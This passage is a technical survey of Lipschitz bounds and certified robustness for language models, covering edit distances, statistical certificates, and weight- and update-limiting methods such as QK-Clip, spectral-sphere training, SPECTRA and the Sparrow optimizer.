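Neither of the distances in use reliably separates changes that preserve meaning from changes that alter it. The Levenshtein distance is the same for a harmless one-letter typo as for the change from "moral" to "amoral". Distance between embeddings might do better, because training can place synonyms close together, but training also tends to bring together words that appear in similar contexts, including opposites such as "hot" and "cold". A radius that reached every synonym of a word might therefore also reach its antonym. Lists of permitted synonyms avoid this problem, but the guarantee then covers only the listed swaps.

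Zhou and colleagues take a statistical approach instead. In the simplest version, they model an edit as random noise that changes each of n input numbers by at most c. For m inputs, they show that a score with Lipschitz constant γ changes by less than

C + c · γ · √(2n · ln(2m/φ))

on all of them, with probability at least 1 − φ. C is a limit on the average shift that the noise causes. With γ = 1, c = 0.01, n = 4,096, m = 100 and φ = 0.05, the second term is 2.6. If distances are Euclidean, this is weaker than the ordinary Lipschitz guarantee, which limits the whole change to c · γ · √n, or 0.64, with certainty. The formula can improve on the ordinary guarantee only for other choices of distance.

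They conclude that a small Lipschitz constant does not ensure robustness when C is large. But C is an average of changes in the score, so a small enough Lipschitz constant would make C small. Their practical point is sounder. In a large pretrained model with no useful Lipschitz bound, subtracting the typical shift from the scores may help against everyday variations in prompts. They also give a version of the formula with the variance of the score in place of γ. Both versions concern random changes, so neither covers an attacker who picks the worst change.

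### From a stable answer to a safe text

Even a perfect certificate for one small edit would guarantee only that the model's answer stays the same, including when that answer is wrong or harmful.

A change of answer may also be harmless. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) discusses this for attacks on training data. If a model's reply normally begins with "You", the usual notion of stability counts every other first word as a failure, although many would be fine. But some small changes do matter, such as the paper's example of a quantity changing from 2.2g to 2.3g. The quantity is probably four tokens long, so a certificate for a single token would not cover it.

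Generated text makes the guarantee harder to obtain, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine are unchanged. If the model always picks its top token, an edit to the prompt that is within the certified radius at every step leaves the first token unchanged, then the second, and so on to the end, so the radius for the whole text is the smallest radius of any step. In a reply of 500 tokens, one near-tie between the top two candidates is enough to make that radius negligible. With a margin of 0.01, the general formula gives a radius of about 0.000003 for the model with a bound of 10.

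Most chatbots choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a certificate would have to limit how much those probabilities change. Small changes can add up over a long reply. If an edit shifts at most 1% of the probability at each step, and both versions use matching random choices, the first token can stay the same at least 99% of the time. Over 500 tokens, the guaranteed chance that the two replies are identical falls to 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

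## Weight limits in large-scale language model training

Developers of large language models also limit weights and attention scores, but usually to make training more stable or faster. Uncontrolled growth in the weights can ruin a training run, and a run with billions of parameters is expensive to repeat. The limits that prevent this growth can be much looser than a certificate would require and need not cover the whole network.

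### Attention scores that grow during training

Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) studied transformers for images, speech, translation and language modelling in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. They found that unstable training often came with a collapse in attention entropy, meaning that tokens put nearly all their attention on very few others. Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix W with γW/σ(W), where σ(W) is the spectral norm of W and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The new matrix has a spectral norm of |γ|, so its norm changes only as fast as γ does.

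One simplified recipe worked without weight decay, learning-rate warm-up, gradual learning-rate decay or the usual LayerNorm before each block. The main extra computation is estimating one spectral norm per matrix. However, because γ has no upper limit, σReparam controls how the norms grow but does not bound them, so it gives no Lipschitz bound for the network.

Large models trained with Muon later had a similar problem. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes a "MaxLogit explosion", in which the largest attention score grows steadily until attention becomes too concentrated and gradients spike. Moonshot dealt with this in Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model from July 2025, by adding an operation called QK-Clip.

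*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) describes the rule QK-Clip applies to each attention head. After each optimizer step, QK-Clip compares the head's largest score since the previous step, S, with a threshold τ. If S is higher, it rescales the query and key weights so that the head's scores shrink by the factor γ = τ/S; otherwise, it leaves the head unchanged. It normally multiplies both sets of weights by √γ, but where several heads share part of the key, it leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching query weights by γ. For example, if τ is 100 and S is 200, γ is 0.5, and the query and key weights each shrink to 71% of their size.

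QK-Clip adds little computation, and Moonshot reported no loss spikes while pretraining K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. But it responds only to scores that the training text has already produced, so other text could still produce larger ones. It also does not change the value matrices or the MLPs. In the earlier example with tokens 0, s and −s, capping scores at 100 caps s at 10, where the slope of attention is 67. Multiplying the value matrix by 1,000 would raise the slope to 67,000 without changing any score.

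*Controlling changes to attention logits* found that QK-Clip was unstable at high learning rates, while normalizing the queries and keys or adjusting their learning rates was enough to control the largest attention score. Some training doesn't need a limit. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model and found that the largest score stayed within 1% of its original value under both AdamW and Muon. A threshold of 100 would have rescaled about 27 heads that already had large scores in the pretrained model.

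### Optimizers that limit each matrix

QK-Clip corrects the weights after a problem appears, while several recent optimizers limit their size from the start. Scion, which Pethick and colleagues introduced in February 2025, averages the old weights with a matrix at the norm limit. It limits hidden matrices by spectral norm and uses other norms for the input and output layers. In tests on nanoGPT models with up to 3 billion parameters, settings tuned on small models carried over to larger ones. That could greatly reduce the compute needed to tune weight limits, but the settings were chosen for low loss, not for a small Lipschitz bound.

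In a 2025 post for Thinking Machines, Jeremy Bernstein proposes a stricter rule that keeps every singular value of a matrix at 1. He argues that such constraints make a matrix's behaviour more predictable and Lipschitz guarantees easier to obtain. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* tested a version of Muon with this rule in GPT-2 pretraining, along with a looser constraint called DGram that lets singular values grow. Attention seemed to need tighter limits than the MLPs. The best combination used the strict rule for attention and DGram for the MLPs. Training diverged with the reverse assignment and with DGram everywhere, probably because growing singular values in attention saturated the softmax.

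Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, hold the RMS-to-RMS norm of each matrix at a chosen constant, which fixes its largest singular value but lets the smaller ones vary. An ordinary Muon step would usually change this norm, so their optimizer adds a multiple of the matrix's top singular direction to the averaged gradient before making all the singular values of the sum equal. It searches for the multiple that leaves the norm almost unchanged, then rescales the weight matrix to remove the remaining error. Because the norm is fixed, the hidden matrices no longer need weight decay.

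The largest dense model in the paper has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. The table compares how quickly each optimizer reached AdamW's final loss of 2.588. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step.

| Optimizer | Steps needed, relative to AdamW | Seconds per step | Total time, relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 100% | 6.73 | 100% |
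| Muon | 88% | 6.88 | 90% |
| Spectral sphere | 81% | 7.67 | 92% |

The new optimizer needed the fewest steps, but its search for the right multiple made each step 11% slower than Muon's, so Muon took slightly less time to reach AdamW's loss. All three used a learning rate tuned for AdamW, which probably understates the benefit of the other two. A simpler version, MuonSphere, skips the search and only rescales the weights before each Muon step, which adds 1% to the time per step. It averaged 56.2% accuracy on a set of standard tests, compared with 56.4% for the full method, 55.3% for Muon and 54.8% for AdamW. Most of the gain over Muon on these tests therefore came from fixing the norm rather than from the search.

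The full method also had the lowest loss in a 200-layer model and in an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But Xie and colleagues found that the largest outliers now came from the residual connections, which the weight limits do not control. Even if every block in the 200-layer model were 1-Lipschitz, the Lipschitz bound with ordinary residual connections would be 2^400, about 10^120.

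Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, limit the updates instead of the weights. Their method, SPECTRA, can be added to AdamW and similar optimizers. It replaces each singular value x of an update with x/√(1 + x²/c²), which never exceeds c. At the recommended c = 10, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.995 and one of 100 becomes 9.95, whereas Muon would make the two equal.

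The table shows validation losses for a model with 780 million parameters. Signum uses only the sign of each entry in the averaged gradient. MARS and AdEMAMix are more elaborate variants of AdamW.

| Optimizer | 16,000 steps | 19,200 steps | 16,000 steps with SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.608 | 2.590 | 2.582 |
| Signum | 2.600 | 2.580 | 2.573 |
| MARS | 2.598 | 2.579 | 2.573 |
| AdEMAMix | 2.591 | 2.571 | 2.574 |

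SPECTRA made each step about 2% slower at this size. For AdamW, Signum and MARS, it lowered the loss more than training 20% longer did. SPECTRA combined with AdEMAMix also gave the lowest loss in short runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Clipped updates and weight decay together limit the size of the weights, for the same reason that Muon has its 1/λ limit. For a square matrix the limit is c/λ, or 100 with c = 10 and the recommended decay strength of 0.1. A chain of 48 matrices at that limit would have a Lipschitz bound of 10^96. In a 160-million-parameter model, AdamW had a loss of 2.958 without clipping and between 2.936 and 2.940 for the tested values of c from 5 to 50. Lowering c to 1, which implies a limit of 10 at the same decay strength, raised the loss to 2.975. This result doesn't isolate the effect of smaller weights, because c = 1 also restricts every update.

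In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used weight limits when fine-tuning language models on "impossible languages". They made these languages by shuffling or reversing English sentences or by placing grammatical markers according to unnatural counting rules. Their Lipschitz-Optimizer extends an ordinary adaptive update by penalizing large weights, clipping each matrix's singular values, pulling the weights towards their starting values and clipping again.

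Jia and colleagues describe a 3–5% reduction in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, but the figures they list show reductions of 4–7%. They also report that training reached the same point in 200 steps instead of 500. These gains may come from any of the method's other additions as well as the clipping. Clipping single matrices gives no certificate for Llama, and they measured prediction, not certified radii.

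### Why SwiGLU needs two limits

A whole-network bound is especially hard to obtain for Llama and most other current models because they replace the plain MLP with a SwiGLU block. This block multiplies its input by two matrices, the gate matrix and the value matrix. It applies the SiLU activation function to the gate result, multiplies the output entry by entry with the value result, and uses a third matrix to bring the product back to the original width.

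For a scalar input and all weights equal to 1, the output of SwiGLU is close to x² for large x, and its slope is close to 2x. SwiGLU has no global Lipschitz bound because this slope grows without limit, as it does for squared ReLU. Pethick showed in November 2026 that both blocks have a finite bound if a normalization layer first limits their input.

The bound for SwiGLU depends on the lengths of the matrices' rows as well as their spectral norms. When the input changes slightly, the change in the gate's output is multiplied, entry by entry, by the value matrix's output. This scales the length of the change by at most the largest entry of the value matrix's output, in absolute value. Each entry comes from one row of the value matrix, so the largest is at most the length of the longest row times the length of the input. The change in the gate's output depends on the spectral norm of the gate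 matrix. The change in the value matrix's output adds a similar term with the two matrices swapped.

If the normalization layer has a gain of 1 and √ε = 1, the block's Lipschitz constant is at most

(√d / 2) · s_o · (1.1 · r_v · s_g + r_g · s_v),

where d is the dimension of the input, s is a spectral norm and r is the length of a matrix's longest row. The subscripts g, v and o stand for the gate, value and output matrices, and 1.1 is the steepest slope of SiLU.

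No row can be longer than the matrix's spectral norm, so limiting the spectral norm alone would also give a finite bound, but limiting row length directly can give a smaller one. The gate and value matrices usually have more rows than columns. Suppose such a matrix has four times as many rows as columns, all its singular values are 1 and all its rows have the same length. Each row then has length 1/2. Capping row length at 1/2 in both matrices halves the guaranteed bound and still allows matrices of this kind. The choice affects 44% of a standard transformer's weights outside the embeddings, which is the share these two matrices hold.

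Pethick derives similar bounds for other blocks. The table uses the same normalization settings and assumes no biases in the squared ReLU block.

| Block | Limits needed | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with a 1-Lipschitz activation | Spectral norms of both matrices | s₁ · s₂ |
| MLP with squared ReLU | Spectral norms of both matrices, rows of the first | √d · s₁ · s₂ · r₁ |
| SwiGLU | Spectral norms of all three matrices, rows of the gate and value matrices | (√d / 2) · s_o · (1.1 · r_v · s_g + r_g · s_v) |
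| Sinkhorn attention | Spectral norms of the query, key, value and output matrices | (1 + 2B · exp(4B)) · s_V · s_O |
| Gated attention | Spectral norm of the output matrix, rows of the gate matrix | s_O · (L + M · r_a / 4) |
| Gated state-space model | Spectral norms of the value and output matrices, rows of the gate matrix | s_O · s_V / (1 − ρ) · (1 + √d · r_a / (4(1 − ρ))) |

For Sinkhorn attention, B is a limit on the size of the scores. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. In its bound, L is the Lipschitz bound of the heads before gating, M is the greatest length of their combined output for one token, and r_a is the length of the gate matrix's longest row. A state-space model reads a text by updating a running state, and ρ is the largest share of the old state that its gates can keep.

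Gates need only a row limit because each one depends on a single row of the weight matrix. In 2026 the Marin project was training a large model with an optimizer based on spectral norms. It reported that the weights of its attention gates kept growing, and it added weight decay to them. Pethick suggests limiting the rows of those weights instead.

### What Sparrow improves

Pethick built these rules into an optimizer called Sparrow. For gate and value matrices in SwiGLU, it first gives all rows of the averaged gradient the same length, then makes the singular values equal as Muon does, and finally shortens any row that is too long. For attention gates, it only sets the length of each row. All other hidden matrices get the usual Muon step.

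Pethick tested the combined limit on a very small network, a single SwiGLU block followed by a linear classifier. The inputs were random vectors with 64 entries, and a second SwiGLU network with fixed weights assigned each vector to one of ten classes. Pethick enforced the limits on the block during training, then calculated the certified radii from the trained weights of both the block and the classifier, so the certificates apply to the whole network.

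Among runs with at least 70% accuracy, the largest median certified radius was 0.0048 with both limits, 0.0040 with Muon and only a spectral limit, and 0.0025 with Adam and a limit on each entry. The highest accuracy was 79.3% with both limits and 77.1% with the spectral limit alone. A typical input has a length of about 8, so even the largest of these radii only covers changes of up to about 0.06% of that length.

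The row limit helped most when the network was wide and the allowed bound was small. In a test with a wider labelling network, Pethick increased the number of hidden units from 4 to 16 times the input dimension. Under the tightest bound, accuracy stayed at about 56% with the spectral limit alone, but rose from 68% to 73% with both limits. With a looser bound, the spectral limit no longer limited the wider networks' accuracy.

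When only 8 of the labelling network's 256 hidden units were active, the row limit gave no advantage. These robustness experiments used a slightly different update from Sparrow's. Sparrow's own update did equally well on the main task but worse than Muon on the task with 8 active units.

The main language model experiments put no limit on the weights and used only Sparrow's update direction. The model had four layers, about a million parameters and standard RMSNorm, and was trained character by character on one pass through the Shakespeare text. With the same step size, Sparrow had a lower final loss than Muon for all ten random seeds, by 0.013 on average. It reached Muon's final loss after 1,220 steps, while Muon took 1,302. Doubling Sparrow's step size widened the average gap to 0.020. Both methods took 2.6 milliseconds to compute the update for a 512 by 128 matrix.

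Sparrow also improved models with attention gates, but only when the gate matrix had more rows than columns. The loss fell by 0.024 compared with Muon, and by 0.015 with Aurora, another optimizer that balances row lengths. In further runs with these gates, Pethick rescaled each hidden matrix after every step to its initial Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This fixes a matrix's overall size but limits its spectral norm only loosely. Sparrow still lowered the loss by 0.007 to 0.009 compared with Muon with the same rescaling. These results suggest that studying Lipschitz bounds can lead to better optimizers even if nobody enforces the bounds. However, the results come from a very small model and do not show that the gain would last in a large one.

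### Repeated blocks and the threshold of 2

Pethick bounded these blocks mainly to train recurrent-depth models, which run the same block many times instead of stacking different ones. Huginn-0125, for example, can do more computation on a question by repeating its shared block more times. If a block has a Lipschitz bound of 1.5, the multiplication rule gives a bound of about 4 × 10^17 for 100 repetitions.

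These models usually add the encoded question to the state again in every round, which prevents this growth. Pethick showed that, after a change of variables, each round computes

new state = ½ · question + ½ · T(old state),

where T is the shared block. If T has a Lipschitz bound of L, one round can multiply the difference between two states by at most L/2. Any L below 2 makes this factor less than 1, so each round brings the states closer together. With L = 1.5, the difference shrinks by at least a quarter per round, and the model settles on the same final state from any starting state. With L = 2.1, the difference could grow by 5% per round, or about 130-fold over 100 rounds.

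The threshold also limits how much a change in the question can affect the model's state. For L between 1 and 2, if the encoded question and the starting state each move by at most some distance, no later state moves by more than 1/(2 − L) times that distance, however many rounds the model runs. This factor is 2 for L = 1.5 and 10 for L = 1.9. A moderate bound on one block therefore limits the change over any number of rounds, whereas in an ordinary deep network the same bound would compound with every layer.

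Training also benefits. To save memory, developers of recurrent-depth models usually calculate gradients through only the last few rounds. Each later round multiplies an earlier round's influence by at most L/2. With L = 1.5, including the last 20 rounds in training reduces the upper bound on the error from ignoring earlier rounds to 0.3% of its initial value. With L = 1.9, the bound falls only to 36%, so training would have to include many more rounds for the same accuracy.

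Giving the question more weight would allow a larger L. If its share is β instead of ½, the threshold is 1/(1 − β), which is 4 for β = 0.75. But a larger share also moves the final state further from a fixed point of T, a state that the block would leave unchanged.

With ordinary residual connections, a shared block made of an attention block and a SwiGLU block has a Lipschitz bound of (1 + L_A)(1 + L_M), where L_A and L_M are the bounds of the two blocks. If L_A and L_M are equal, each must be below about 0.41 to keep the product under the threshold of 2. Replacing the residual sums with weighted averages, as Large and colleagues do, would let both rise to 1 or slightly above. Pethick's repeated language models used ordinary residual connections and no weight limits, so they were not guaranteed to meet the threshold. Sparrow lowered their loss by 0.012 to 0.027 compared with Muon, but this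 experiment did not test the benefits of a bounded block. A bound for the complete model would also have to include the layers before and after the repeated block.

### From limited matrices to a bounded network

Pethick's formula also shows roughly how far the large runs are from a useful bound. The 1.7-billion-parameter model of Xie and colleagues has 28 layers, and its SwiGLU blocks widen vectors from 2,048 entries to 6,144. If every matrix in these blocks has an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1, the gate and value matrices have rows of equal norm, and RMSNorm has a gain of 1 and ε = 0.00001, then each SwiGLU block has a bound of about 15,000. Multiplying this bound over 28 layers gives about 10^117, before counting attention or the residual connections.

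Raising √ε to 1, as Pethick proposes, would lower each block's bound to about 48 and the product of the bounds to about 10^47. To reduce each block's bound to 1, a designer could shrink the gate and value matrices by a further factor of about 7 each. Because the block multiplies the results of these two matrices together, its output would typically become about 50 times smaller, leaving it little influence on the network's predictions.

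Training reaches lower loss with larger weights than this. When Xie and colleagues compared norm limits, a limit of 2 gave the lowest loss. Doubling all three norms in a SwiGLU block makes its bound eight times as large, which multiplies the bound for 28 layers by about 10^25. A looser limit can therefore improve training while making the bound useless.

None of the methods tested here on models with more than a billion parameters bounds the whole network. They limit attention scores, updates or single matrices, and leave other parts of the calculation unbounded or let their bounds multiply. For example, QK-Clip does not guarantee a limit on the attention scores of Kimi K2, by far the largest of these models, for text the model has not yet processed.
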